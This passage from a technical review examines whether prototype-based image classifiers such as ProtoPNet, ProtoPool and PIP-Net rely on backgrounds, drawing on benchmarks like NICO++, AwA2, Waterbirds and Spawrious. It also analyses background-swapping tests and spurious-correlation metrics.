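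The researchers had to adapt the training to images with several labels. They replaced the cross-entropy with a multi-label margin loss, which pushes the scores of the attributes an animal has above the scores of those it lacks. For ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, they averaged the cluster and separation losses over the labels. The cluster loss therefore encourages the model to find a match for a "stripes" prototype in every zebra photograph, even if tall grass hides the stripes, and that match could be a patch of grass.

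The accuracies of 41–62% look poor beside F1 scores above 91%. The paper does not define accuracy for this task, but the gap makes sense if a photograph counts as correct only when the network gets all 49 attributes right. The F1 score gives credit for partly correct answers. It combines precision, the share of predicted attributes that are correct, with recall, the share of true attributes that the network finds:

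$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If an animal has 20 of the attributes and the network predicts 17 of them plus three that the animal lacks, precision and recall are both 17/20, so the F1 score is 85%. Under the stricter measure, the photograph counts as a failure.

Small error rates add up quickly over 49 attributes. If errors were independent, a network that was right about each attribute 98.3% of the time would get all 49 right in about 43% of photographs. At 99% per attribute, the figure would be about 61%. Real errors probably occur in groups, because mistaking one species for another makes several attributes wrong at once.

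The margin loss may also lower the accuracy. It trains the network to rank the attributes within each photograph without setting a fixed cut-off between "present" and "absent". A network could rank all 49 attributes correctly and still misclassify one because of where the cut-off lies.

The F1 scores show that the networks get most attributes right. Schlinge and colleagues' conclusion from the low accuracy, that prototype networks struggle to extract understandable features, therefore seems too pessimistic.

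### Background overlap on the birds

Schlinge and colleagues could measure background overlap only on CUB, because the other three collections had no object masks. They cropped the photographs to the bird and drew the saliency maps with PRP, which traces a prototype's score back to the pixels. ProtoPNet had the lowest background overlap and ProtoPool the highest. An earlier version of the paper gives the figures and the results of adding noise outside a box around the highlighted pixels.

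| Network | Background overlap | Object overlap | Change in prototype score after noise | Change in box location after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.7 ± 11.8% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 42.8% |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 23.6 ± 11.2% | 10.5% | 3.7% | 42.9% |
| ProtoPool | 84.8 ± 2.7% | 2.0% | 44.0% | 44.9% |
| PIP-Net | 60.4 ± 0.3% | 5.3% | 0.03% | 43.5% |

Combining the two overlap measures gives an estimate of how much of the cropped picture the bird fills. The highlighted pixels make up 5% of the picture. For ProtoPNet, about 75% of these pixels lie on the bird, so the highlighted part of the bird covers about 3.8% of the picture. That part is 10.3% of the bird's area, so the bird fills roughly 36% of the picture. The same calculation gives about 38% for the other two designs.

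Placing the highlighted pixels at random would therefore put 62–64% of them on the background. ProtoPNet's overlap with the background is far below that level, so its maps clearly highlight the bird more than chance would. ProtoPool's maps highlight the background more than chance would, and PIP-Net's are close to chance. PIP-Net's result might arise because its prototypes follow the bird's outline instead of matching its surroundings, since highlighting along an outline falls partly on each side. Schlinge and colleagues suggest this explanation for prototypes with similar average relevance inside and outside the bird.

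They attribute the ranking to ProtoPool and PIP-Net sharing prototypes between classes, which suits backgrounds that many classes have in common. This is plausible, but the three designs also differ in their similarity functions, training losses and number of prototypes, so comparing them cannot show that sharing is the cause.

The noise test casts some doubt on PRP's maps. When the researchers added noise outside the box, PIP-Net's prototype scores hardly changed, but the box's location changed by 43.5%. The maps can therefore change a lot when the score barely changes. An overlap figure averaged over many images may still be meaningful, but a single map is weak evidence.

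ProtoPool's scores changed by 44%, so the pixels outside the box clearly affected them. Focal similarity may explain part of this. It subtracts the average similarity from the maximum, so when the two are close, the score is small and a slight change in either can alter it by a large percentage. ProtoPool's scores also changed by 49% when the researchers slightly altered whole bird photographs, so its prototypes seem sensitive to image changes in general, not just to changes in the background.

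### Example pictures from NICO and AwA2

For NICO and AwA2, the paper gives only example saliency maps. Each map shows the top 5% of pixels for the prototype that responded most strongly to a photograph. In these examples, ProtoPool looked more focused on the object and PIP-Net less so, which contradicts the results on the birds.

A few pictures cannot establish a trend, especially when each shows only one prototype and the maps change easily. The difference could still be real, because ProtoPool might need the background less when the classes are as distinct as cows and monkeys. Schlinge and colleagues argue that its shared prototypes work better when basic shapes are enough to separate the classes, and its prototypes were further apart in the feature space on NICO than on the birds.

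Schlinge and colleagues did run the continuity tests on NICO and AwA2, and the results provide some indirect evidence. The researchers changed brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5%, shifted the hue slightly, and added noise, blur and JPEG compression, all at once. ProtoPNet's prototype scores changed by 58.6% on NICO, compared with 16.9% on the birds. The researchers conclude that ProtoPNet tends to rely on simpler, low-level features when the task is easy.

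A prototype could use colour and texture to recognise either grass or fur. Because the changes affected the whole picture, the test cannot distinguish reliance on one from reliance on the other. The predictions were much more stable than the prototypes. The class that ProtoPNet had originally predicted moved by an average of 0.28 places in its ranking of the ten animals, so at least 72% of the predictions must have stayed the same.

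The final layer also affects how much a background prototype could matter. ProtoPNet's final layer has 500 weights on NICO, one for each pair of prototype and animal. About 60% were zero after training, leaving roughly 200, but 50 would have been enough if each prototype counted only towards its own animal. A "cow" prototype that matched grass could therefore have raised the score for "horse" or lowered the score for "bear" as well. On AwA2, about 82% of the weights were non-zero and the ratio of negative to positive weights was 0.95, so five displayed prototypes can explain only a small part of a decision there.

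PIP-Net's final layer was much simpler, with only about 1.1% of its 20,480 weights on NICO non-zero. That is roughly 225 weights for 214 prototypes, so nearly every prototype must have supported just one animal. A grass prototype that supports cows, sheep and horses together is therefore unlikely, but a background typical of only one animal could still have its own prototype.

### The effect of pruning ProtoPNet

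ProtoPNet's pruning rule deletes a prototype when too few of its nearest training patches come from its own class. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that pruning harmed performance. If the deleted prototypes represented background, the drop in performance would mean that the network had used background to classify images.

The accuracy figures only weakly support that inference. Pruning changed ProtoPNet's accuracy from 70.18% to 69.12% on the birds, from 90.04% to 90.19% on NICO and from 43.86% to 40.61% on AwA2. All three changes are within the spread between runs.

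On NICO, pruning left all 50 prototypes in place in every run, so the gain of 0.15 points must have another cause, such as refitting the final weights. The result does not show whether background prototypes mattered.

On AwA2, pruning removed about 22 of the 490 prototypes. Average accuracy fell by 3.25 points, but its standard deviation rose from 3.0 to 8.5 points, which suggests that one or two runs went badly. The F1 score barely changed.

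Pruning may still have caused a small but real drop in accuracy. Each pruned network comes from one of the original four, so it would be best to compare the two versions of each network. A drop of one point in all four runs would be fairly convincing even if accuracy differed by several points between runs, but the paper gives only averages. Accuracy also fell by 0.83 points on the cars, where pruning removed 9% of the prototypes, so it fell on all three collections where pruning removed any.

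Even a consistent drop would not show that the background mattered, because the rule can also delete sound prototypes of shared parts. On the birds, pruning reduced the background overlap by only about one percentage point, with a standard deviation of more than 11. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the rule did not effectively remove background prototypes, and suggest that many prototypes mix object and background, so deleting whole prototypes cannot separate the two.

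The contrastivity tests offer some support for this view. On NICO, the average cosine distance between ProtoPNet prototypes of the same animal rounded to 0.00, where 0 means that two vectors point in the same direction. A class with one prototype for the muzzle and another for the grass should have more varied vectors. However, ProtoPNet classified most birds correctly even though its prototypes for different species were only 0.01 apart on average, so small differences can still matter.

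### Differences from the original training

The networks did worse than in their original papers, by about 8% for PIP-Net and 5–10% for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on birds and cars. Schlinge and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's lower performance to the grid, which they reduced from 28 by 28 cells to 7 by 7 to make the comparison fairer. The coarser grid could also affect background overlap, because each cell covers 16 times as much of the picture and is more likely to contain both a wing and the leaves behind it.

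For ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, the researchers who ran these tests halved the length of the prototype vectors from 256 to 128, because the longer ones gave unstable results in their setup. Their classes had uneven numbers of training images, so they gave rarer classes more weight in the classification loss, but not in the cluster and separation losses. The original researchers had instead balanced the classes by adding altered copies of the images before training. On AwA2, the margin loss did not allow such weighting, although some attributes are much more common than others. Better-trained networks might therefore be more accurate and have different prototypes.

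### Birds with and without cropping

Schlinge and Meinert used QuanProto again in *ProtoMask*, written with two other researchers. It covers birds, dogs and cars, and does not repeat the tests on NICO or AwA2. But it compares networks trained and tested on cropped bird photographs with networks trained and tested on full ones, which contain more background.

| Network | Accuracy on cropped photographs | Accuracy on full photographs |
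|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 68.62 ± 0.72% | 63.47 ± 0.26% |
| ProtoPool | 67.74 ± 1.20% | 67.20 ± 0.37% |
| PIP-Net | 74.38 ± 0.33% | 71.77 ± 0.18% |

ProtoPNet lost the most accuracy on full photographs, although it had the lowest background overlap in the earlier study. ProtoPool had the highest overlap and lost almost no accuracy. A network's background overlap on cropped birds therefore poorly predicts its accuracy on pictures with more background.

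The comparison does not isolate the effect of background, because the bird also covers fewer grid cells and appears in less detail in a full photograph, and the researchers tuned the training settings separately for full photographs. A network that has learned to associate ducks with water could even do better with more of the surroundings visible, as long as the test photographs also show ducks on water.

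Without cropping, the share of non-zero weights in ProtoPNet's final layer also rose from 0.6% to 16%, or from about 2,600 to 65,000 of its 400,000 weights. The new training settings may be responsible, but the few prototypes displayed now explain much less of each decision.

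## What accuracy in new contexts can and cannot show

Suppose a prototype network recognises 90% of dogs in familiar contexts but only 70% in new ones, and some of its explanations show grass. It is tempting to conclude that its prototypes rely on the background. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Only the background changed between the familiar photographs and the new ones.
2. The training data rewarded the network for using the background.
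3. The fall in accuracy came from the network's use of the background.
4. The prototypes shown to the user carry that dependence.

### From a fall in accuracy to a verdict on prototypes

A new context often changes which parts of the animal are visible, as well as the background. When a dog swims, the water hides its legs and most of its body. A network that recognised dogs by their legs would fail on swimming dogs even if it used no background pixels. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that water was the hardest of six NICO++ contexts for every backbone tested. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights scored 41.4% on water and 51.3% on grass, and a pretrained vision transformer scored 72.7% on water and 83.8% on grass. Either hidden bodies or a reliance on dry-land backgrounds could explain the gap.

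Even if only the background changes, it may not have helped the network tell the classes apart during training. For example, dogs and cats might each appear half on grass and half on snow in the training photographs, and on streets in the test photographs. Many standard tests in domain generalisation, the study of how well models handle data from sources absent from training, are like this. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) notes that the features of a source, such as its visual style, do not correlate with the classes in these tests, and *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar point about DomainBed, a widely used suite of them. A network might still learn to recognise a dog by its fur and the grass together, and so do worse without grass, but training doesn't particularly encourage this.

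A network can also use the background and lose accuracy for some other reason, for example because the dogs in the new photographs are smaller or partly hidden. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each test image a score for how easily a model confuses it with other classes. New datasets had higher average scores than the familiar test set, and this shift was a major source of lost accuracy. The score doesn't separate the possible causes, though, because a ship on an unusual background and a distant ship can both confuse a model.

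A second network trained on balanced backgrounds, like the one Murali and colleagues used for cows and birds, gives a better estimate of how much accuracy the original network lost because it relied on the background. If the original network drops from 90% to 70% on the new photographs and the second network scores 78% on them, reliance on the background accounts for roughly 8 of the 20 points lost.

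Even if the network fails on street scenes because it relied on grass, the grass prototype that the user sees may have almost no weight in the final layer. The errors may instead come from a muzzle prototype whose vector also holds information about the surroundings. Deleting the grass prototype would then change almost nothing, and the user would keep the muzzle prototype that caused the errors.

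### When accuracy does not fall

It is also unsafe to conclude from steady accuracy, such as the scores of about 90% on NICO, that the prototypes represent the object.

Two hypothetical classifiers distinguish dogs from cats. Both recognise the animal itself in 80% of photographs. In the other 20%, where the animal is hard to make out, classifier A guesses at random and classifier B chooses the animal that usually appears on that background. The table shows how accurate they would be as the link between animal and background weakens and then reverses.

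| Photographs whose background suggests the right animal | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 90% | 99% |
| 70% | 90% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 81% |

At 70%, classifier B loses only five points and still beats classifier A, which ignores the background. A researcher who saw only this test might conclude that B was more robust. B falls behind A only when the background suggests the wrong animal more often than the right one.

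Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks have this weakness. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate on new data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Some researchers take this as a sign that spurious correlations do little harm in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a change in the data exposes reliance on spurious features, and show that the pattern disappears under those conditions. They still found the pattern in most of the leading datasets they examined, and conclude that these datasets are misspecified because they lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. A related analysis, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, identifies reliable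 tests as those in which the spurious correlation is reversed or much weaker in the new data.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. Testing the model on untreated patients would expose this problem, but testing it at a second hospital would not if most of the diagnosed patients there also had tubes.

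An average can also hide failures on part of the test set. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches a test set for images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy, the reverse of the usual pattern. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test images. Such a search might find some of these images by chance, but the subsets were also coherent in content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

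The same could happen on NICO. A network that got only half the answers right on 5% of the photographs could still score 90% overall if it scored about 92% on the rest. If that 5% were the photographs with misleading backgrounds, you couldn't tell from the overall score that the network did worse on them.

### The statistic K and what it implies for NICO++

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) investigates why benchmarks for spurious correlations disagree about which training methods work. It first compares published results for 22 methods. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, but the second worst on NICO++. Across all the methods, worst-group accuracies on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Scores varied by similar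 amounts on both benchmarks, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the methods were not simply too close together to rank.

Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should meet three requirements:

- Standard training should do much worse on some groups (combinations of class and context) than on others.
- Different training methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
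- The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they needed to measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They argue that this depends on how often the class and the context occur together, how easily a model can learn the context, and how easily it can learn the class. Counting how often dogs appear on grass measures only the first of these.

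Their statistic, K, compares two networks with the same architecture. One has standard training. The other has reweighted training, in which each image's weight is inversely proportional to the size of its group, so that 50 dogs on snow have as much total influence as 1,000 dogs on grass. The reweighted network therefore gains less by relying on the usual background. K is the logarithm of a ratio:

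$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{standard}})}$$

$X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the images and correct labels of the worst test group, and $P$ is the probability a network gives to those labels. For a single image, if the reweighted network gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and the standard one gives it 0.2, the natural logarithm of the ratio is log 3, or about 1.1. K is high when penalising the shortcut helps a lot, and negative when the reweighted network predicts the worst group less well than the standard one.

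Bell and colleagues checked K on altered versions of existing benchmarks. K rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. It fell when they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds, which made the shortcut less useful, and rose when they added noise to the birds. They also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, which had the same K as the original.

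The table gives K for the eight benchmarks in the main study. The last column is the standard deviation of accuracy across groups after standard training.

| Benchmark | Material | K | Spread between groups, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Faces, with hair colour linked to gender | 2.39 | 23.6 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 1.35 | 31.5 |
| Waterbirds | Birds on land or water | 1.32 | 12.7 |
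| CivilComments | Online comments | 1.00 | 19.4 |
| MetaShift | Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.8 |
| ImageNetBG | Objects on various backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.7 |
| MultiNLI | Pairs of sentences | −0.15 | 10.8 |
| NICO++ | Objects in labelled contexts | −0.47 | 11.1 |

Accuracy varies between groups almost as much on NICO++ as on Waterbirds, yet the two datasets have very different K values. A large accuracy gap between groups is therefore poor evidence of a spurious correlation.

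The number of groups may explain part of the gap on NICO++. Its public portion has 60 classes in six contexts, or 360 combinations, whereas Waterbirds has four. If a network had a true accuracy of 75% on every combination, and each had 50 test images, the lowest score would by chance be about 69% among four combinations and about 56% among 360. Some combinations, such as small objects in dim light, are probably also harder than others.

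ImageNetBG failed all three of Bell and colleagues' requirements, and MultiNLI did not agree most with the benchmarks closest to it in K. Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a training method by its results on the benchmark whose K is most similar to the target dataset's. They did not reject NICO++, which was the closest match for Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from around the world. Choosing by similarity gave the best result on five of the eight datasets where they could compare it with choosing by average performance. Support for the agreement requirement is weaker, because each benchmark had only a few others to compare with, and one of those compared with Waterbirds was Citybirds, a near copy of it.

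For NICO++, the low K means that a poor score on an ordinary split is weak evidence about whether a network relied on the background. A low K doesn't mean that networks ignore backgrounds in NICO++ photographs. K describes one model trained on one selection of images, and Murali and colleagues' selection of cows and birds, with its 90% correlation, would probably give a much higher K.

The study also ranked training methods and did not test explanations, so it provides no evidence about where prototypes match. It did not include the original NICO or AwA2. Calculating K by context for AwA2 would first require labelling the context of each photograph.

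### What a pretrained backbone has already seen

A researcher can exclude photographs of dogs in water from the experiment's training data, but the network's backbone may have been pretrained on similar images. ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs, including some in water, so a backbone pretrained on it may already represent a swimming dog as a dog.

Yu and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing two ways to adapt a pretrained network. Linear probing trains only the last layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, so it makes more use of the new training images. If accuracy in a new context came mainly from those images, fine-tuning should do better.

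Fine-tuning was often no more accurate than linear probing. On OfficeHome, which contains everyday objects in four visual styles, a ResNet-50 pretrained with ImageNet's labels averaged 67.9% accuracy with linear probing and 65.5% with fine-tuning. The result also depended on how closely the test images resembled ImageNet. On PACS, linear probing was slightly more accurate on photographs (97.7% against 97.4%) but much less accurate on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%).

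The table shows the results on NICO++, averaged over the six contexts, when each was absent from training.

| Pretraining of the ResNet-50 | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs with labels | 74.1% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet photographs without labels | 58.0% | 71.1% |

With labelled pretraining, a classifier with only its last layer trained on NICO++ came within two points of a fully trained network overall. It was slightly more accurate on grass and outdoor photographs and less accurate in the other four contexts, with the largest gap, 6.4 points, in dim light. Without pretraining, a ResNet-50 reached only 49.1%. Most of the accuracy on NICO++ therefore does not depend on adapting the backbone to the NICO++ training images.

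Yu and colleagues call this leakage of test information and recommend pretraining without labels or training from scratch. Their evidence for leakage in a strict sense is less conclusive. Linear probing can also outperform fine-tuning because fine-tuning damages good general features, as they note. Pretraining without labels uses the same ImageNet photographs, so the backbone has still been trained on images of dogs in water. The lower scores after this pretraining may reflect weaker features. A cleaner experiment would remove images of dogs in water from ImageNet, pretrain the backbone again and measure how far accuracy on swimming dogs fell.

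The choice of pretraining also changes which methods appear to work. Yu and colleagues ranked ten training methods under each type of pretraining and compared each ranking with the one for models trained from scratch. The rank correlation was 0.26 for labelled pretraining and about 0.6 for pretraining without labels. Choosing a model's settings by its test accuracy is a smaller source of error. When Yu and colleagues did this separately for each test context on NICO++, the average score rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

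AwA2 has a similar problem when researchers use it for zero-shot learning. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports the criticism that ImageNet's 1,000 classes contain much information about the supposedly unseen classes, and that some of those classes are not unseen.

How much ImageNet pretraining matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. It is not a problem for someone who wants a classifier that works on swimming dogs. A researcher who claims that a prototype design made the network robust needs to rule out pretraining as the cause, for example by comparing the network with an ordinary classifier, which Schlinge and colleagues did not do. Pretraining is weak evidence that prototypes represent the object, because features learned from ImageNet can represent both dogs and grass.

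### Backgrounds in newer backbones

Newer backbones tend to do better in new contexts. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a vision transformer pretrained without labels averaged 79.6% accuracy on NICO++ after fine-tuning, 8.5 points more than a ResNet-50 also pretrained without labels. But relying on the background seldom lowers accuracy on NICO++, so the improvement does not show that the newer network relies on it less.

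Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, used a harder test. They studied CLIP and SigLIP 2, whose backbones learn by matching images with text. They trained classifiers on Waterbirds with 95% or 100% of the birds on their usual background, and tested them on equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background.

| Backbone and training | Average, 95% | Worst group, 95% | Average, 100% | Worst group, 100% |
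|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear probing | 79.8% | 61.6% | 62.4% | 24.5% |
| CLIP, fine-tuning | 88.8% | 72.6% | 61.7% | 23.8% |
| SigLIP 2, linear probing | 83.6% | 67.4% | 63.2% | 21.9% |
| SigLIP 2, fine-tuning | 86.9% | 70.3% | 59.2% | 19.4% |

When every training bird was on its usual background, the classifiers misclassified more than three-quarters of the images in their worst group. The newer SigLIP 2 did no better than CLIP. A classifier that used only the background would average 50% accuracy on this test and score zero on its worst group, so these classifiers must have used the birds to some extent.

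The results at 95% are harder to interpret. With no training on Waterbirds, CLIP classified the birds by comparing each image with text descriptions, and its worst-group accuracy was 51.3%. Training on data with a 95% correlation raised that figure by ten points. Some of the remaining gap may come from associations that CLIP learned in pretraining, or from birds that are hard to recognise on any background.

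Zaazou and Thomas also developed a method that makes the backbone ignore backgrounds. It pastes an object onto many random backgrounds, averages the resulting features, and trains the backbone to produce that average whichever background appears. With linear probing and a 100% correlation, CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose from 24.5% to 91.8%. A control network trained on the same pasted images with an ordinary classification loss reached 71.4%, so the extra images explain much of the improvement, but not all of it.

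The method also helped on real photographs. Zaazou and Thomas trained a classifier on cars and trucks from NICO++, with every car on grass and every truck on water, and the method raised worst-group accuracy by 30 points over unmodified CLIP. Networks can therefore depend heavily on context in NICO++ photographs when context predicts the class in the training data, even though the benchmark's K is low.

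In another experiment, they pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared the features of each combined picture with the sum of the features of its two parts. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2, a backbone pretrained on images without labels. The high values suggest that SigLIP 2 and CLIP keep information about the background as a separate component. DINOv2 could still keep this information despite its lower value, if it combines object and background in a less additive way. Zaazou and Thomas ran their Waterbirds comparison on CLIP and SigLIP 2, so it doesn't show how DINOv2 would behave.

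A classifier need not rely on the background, even if its backbone retains that information. In the 95% condition, DFR retrained the last layer and reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.3% with CLIP and 92.2% with SigLIP 2. The features already contained enough information about the birds, and the outcome depended on how the classifier used them. In a prototype network, the prototypes and final weights determine which features are used, so a newer backbone would not by itself keep grass out of the explanation.

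## Tests that change the background or remove the prototype

A more direct test keeps the object and replaces only the background. The object has the same pose, size and lighting in both images, so any change in the model's output must come from the new background or from the editing itself.

### Waterbirds and Spawrious

Waterbirds is one of the most widely used datasets for studying reliance on backgrounds. According to *ExMap* (2024), the dataset's creators used object masks to cut the birds out of the CUB photographs, then pasted them onto pictures from Places, a collection of scenes. The land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests, and the water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes. Classifiers must separate waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds.

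Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the number of training images in each group.

| Training group | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% |

A classifier that used only the background would be right for 95% of these images, while one that always answered "landbird" would be right for 77%. The background is therefore a strong shortcut, which fits the dataset's high value of K. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that had an average accuracy of 81.4% but only 40.0% in its worst group.

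Waterbirds uses each CUB photograph only once, so its standard test compares different birds on different backgrounds. It doesn't show how switching one bird's background from a lake to a forest changes the network's prediction.

*Spawrious* uses 152,064 images generated by the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, with no pasting. The images show bulldogs, dachshunds, Labradors and corgis in six settings: beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow. The researchers also varied the dog's fur and pose and the time of day, and used a captioning model to filter out pictures without a recognisable dog.

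In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own usual background. In the easiest version, 97% of bulldogs in one half of the training data and 87% in the other half are in the desert. The remaining bulldogs are on a beach, where the other breeds also sometimes appear. All the test bulldogs are on dirt, the usual background for Labradors in training.

In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share two backgrounds. Bulldogs and dachshunds might appear on dirt and in the jungle, and Labradors and corgis on snow and on a beach. The test images swap the two pairs of backgrounds. A classifier that used only the background would get about 94% of the one-to-one training images right, but only 50% of the many-to-many ones. It would get every test image wrong in both cases.

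| Version | One-to-one | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72.2% | 72.5% |
| Medium | 69.9% | 51.4% |
| Hard | 65.7% | 47.0% |

These are the test accuracies of a pretrained ResNet-18 with standard training. Guessing would give 25%, so the network did use the dogs to some extent. The researchers chose the difficulty levels based on how well a standard classifier performed, which partly explains the low score on the hardest version.

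The many-to-many versions would be useful for comparing ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. ProtoPNet's separation loss discourages a jungle prototype that responds to both bulldogs and dachshunds, whereas ProtoPool lets the two breeds share one. ProtoPool might therefore lose more accuracy when the backgrounds swap.

Generating whole pictures avoids cut edges, but the dog also changes along with the scene. Stable Diffusion might draw dogs with thicker fur in the snow, for example. Spawrious is therefore better for measuring how often a network fails than for measuring how one prototype responds to a new background.

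### Automated background swapping

Roder and Schweighofer used background swapping to train more robust classifiers. Their method, AutoBackSwap, uses a detector network to identify which patches of a training image belong to the object and a second network to fill the hole the object leaves in the background. It then pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds and trains the classifier on the resulting images. For Waterbirds, the detector needed only 287 images with labelled patches.

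In the AutoBackSwap experiments, networks were trained on the full Waterbirds training set and on a version without the 240 images in which the bird and background do not match. The table compares AutoBackSwap with standard training, with DFR, which retrains the last layer, and with an earlier swapping method that needs an object mask for every training image.

| Training method | Worst group, full training set | Worst group, no mismatched images |
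|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Earlier swapping method | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | Over 92.7% | 92.2% |

Removing 5% of the training images more than halved the worst-group accuracy of standard training. DFR failed because it needs examples that break the correlation, whereas AutoBackSwap creates its own.

The gap of almost 59 points between AutoBackSwap and standard training is strong evidence that the network with standard training relied on the background. AutoBackSwap also resizes, moves and rotates the birds, which helps a little, but general changes to the training images cannot explain the gap. When Roder and Schweighofer mixed images together and altered their colours without swapping backgrounds, worst-group accuracy fell to 15.9%.

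One objection to such methods is that pasted pictures look unnatural. Roder and Schweighofer found that this matters little for training, since filling the hole with scrambled pixels, or not filling it at all, could still give strong results. Their test on Waterbirds does not show how well this applies to ordinary photographs, because every Waterbirds image is itself a pasted picture.

The detector also labels patches instead of single pixels, so coarse patches include some of the old background around the bird. Finer patches follow the bird's outline better but are harder for the detector to learn. The high worst-group accuracy suggests that any old background left around the bird did not give the classifier a very useful shortcut.

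### Measuring each prototype before and after a swap

Unnatural images are a bigger problem when the network being tested was trained only on ordinary photographs. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) found that removing the traces of JPEG compression from an image could greatly lower the score of ProtoPNet's top prototype. The cut edge left by a background swap might also lower the score, even if the prototype relies little on the background.

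A control picture with the same kind of edge would help to separate the two effects. The test could proceed as follows:

1. Cut out an object with its mask and choose new backgrounds that contain no other object of its class.
2. Paste the object onto a new background of its usual type, such as a cow onto a different meadow. This is the control picture.
3. Paste the same object, at the same size and position, onto another type of background, such as a beach. This is the swapped picture.
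4. For both pictures, record every prototype's score, the position of its best match and the total score of every class.
5. Calculate how much each prototype contributed to the change in the correct class's lead over its closest rival.
6. In the swapped picture, reset the score of a suspected background prototype to its control value and see whether the original answer returns.
7. Repeat the test with many objects and several backgrounds of each type.

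Finding suitable backgrounds takes some care. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) notes that Waterbirds pictures occasionally have extra birds in the background.

The fifth step is simple because a prototype network's class scores are weighted sums. If $w_{c,p}$ and $w_{r,p}$ are the weights of prototype $p$ for the correct class and the rival, and $s_p$ is its score, the lead changes by

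$$\sum_p (w_{c,p}-w_{r,p})\left(s_p^{\text{control}}-s_p^{\text{swapped}}\right)$$

If each prototype in the earlier cow example has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, moving the cow from grass to a beach changes the lead of "cow" over "bird" from 2.8 to −0.4, a drop of 3.2. The grass prototype accounts for 1.4 of this drop and the water prototype for 1.8, while the muzzle and wing prototypes contribute nothing. Resetting either the grass or the water score to its original value would restore the answer "cow".

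The position of the best match is also informative. If a prototype still matches the cow's muzzle when the background changes but its score drops, the feature vector at the muzzle must contain information about the scene. A measure of background overlap would miss this because the highlighted region stays on the cow.

ProtoPool needs an extra check because its focal similarity subtracts the average match over the whole grid from the maximum. Suppose a muzzle prototype has a similarity of 5 in two cells and 0.5 in the other 47, which gives a score of about 4.3. If a new background raises those 47 values to 1, the score falls to about 3.8, even though the match at the muzzle is unchanged. Recording the maximum and the average separately would show which one changed.

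In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) tested ProtoPNet by pasting the birds from CUB's test photographs onto the backgrounds of other species and filling any gaps with random pixels. They then compared a ProtoPNet trained on full photographs with one trained on birds without backgrounds. They used the difference in F1 score between the two networks to identify the 20 species for which the background seemed to mislead ProtoPNet most. This comparison measures the whole network's performance, so it doesn't show which prototypes caused the errors.

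*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) examines individual prototypes trained on Waterbirds, although these represent whole images instead of regions. One prototype grouped standing gulls on many different backgrounds. The images closest to another showed grebes, auklets, guillemots and terns, often in front of bamboo or on land. This second prototype might respond to bamboo or to compact, dark birds. Pasting the same birds onto a lake would help show which.

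### BAM and FunnyBirds

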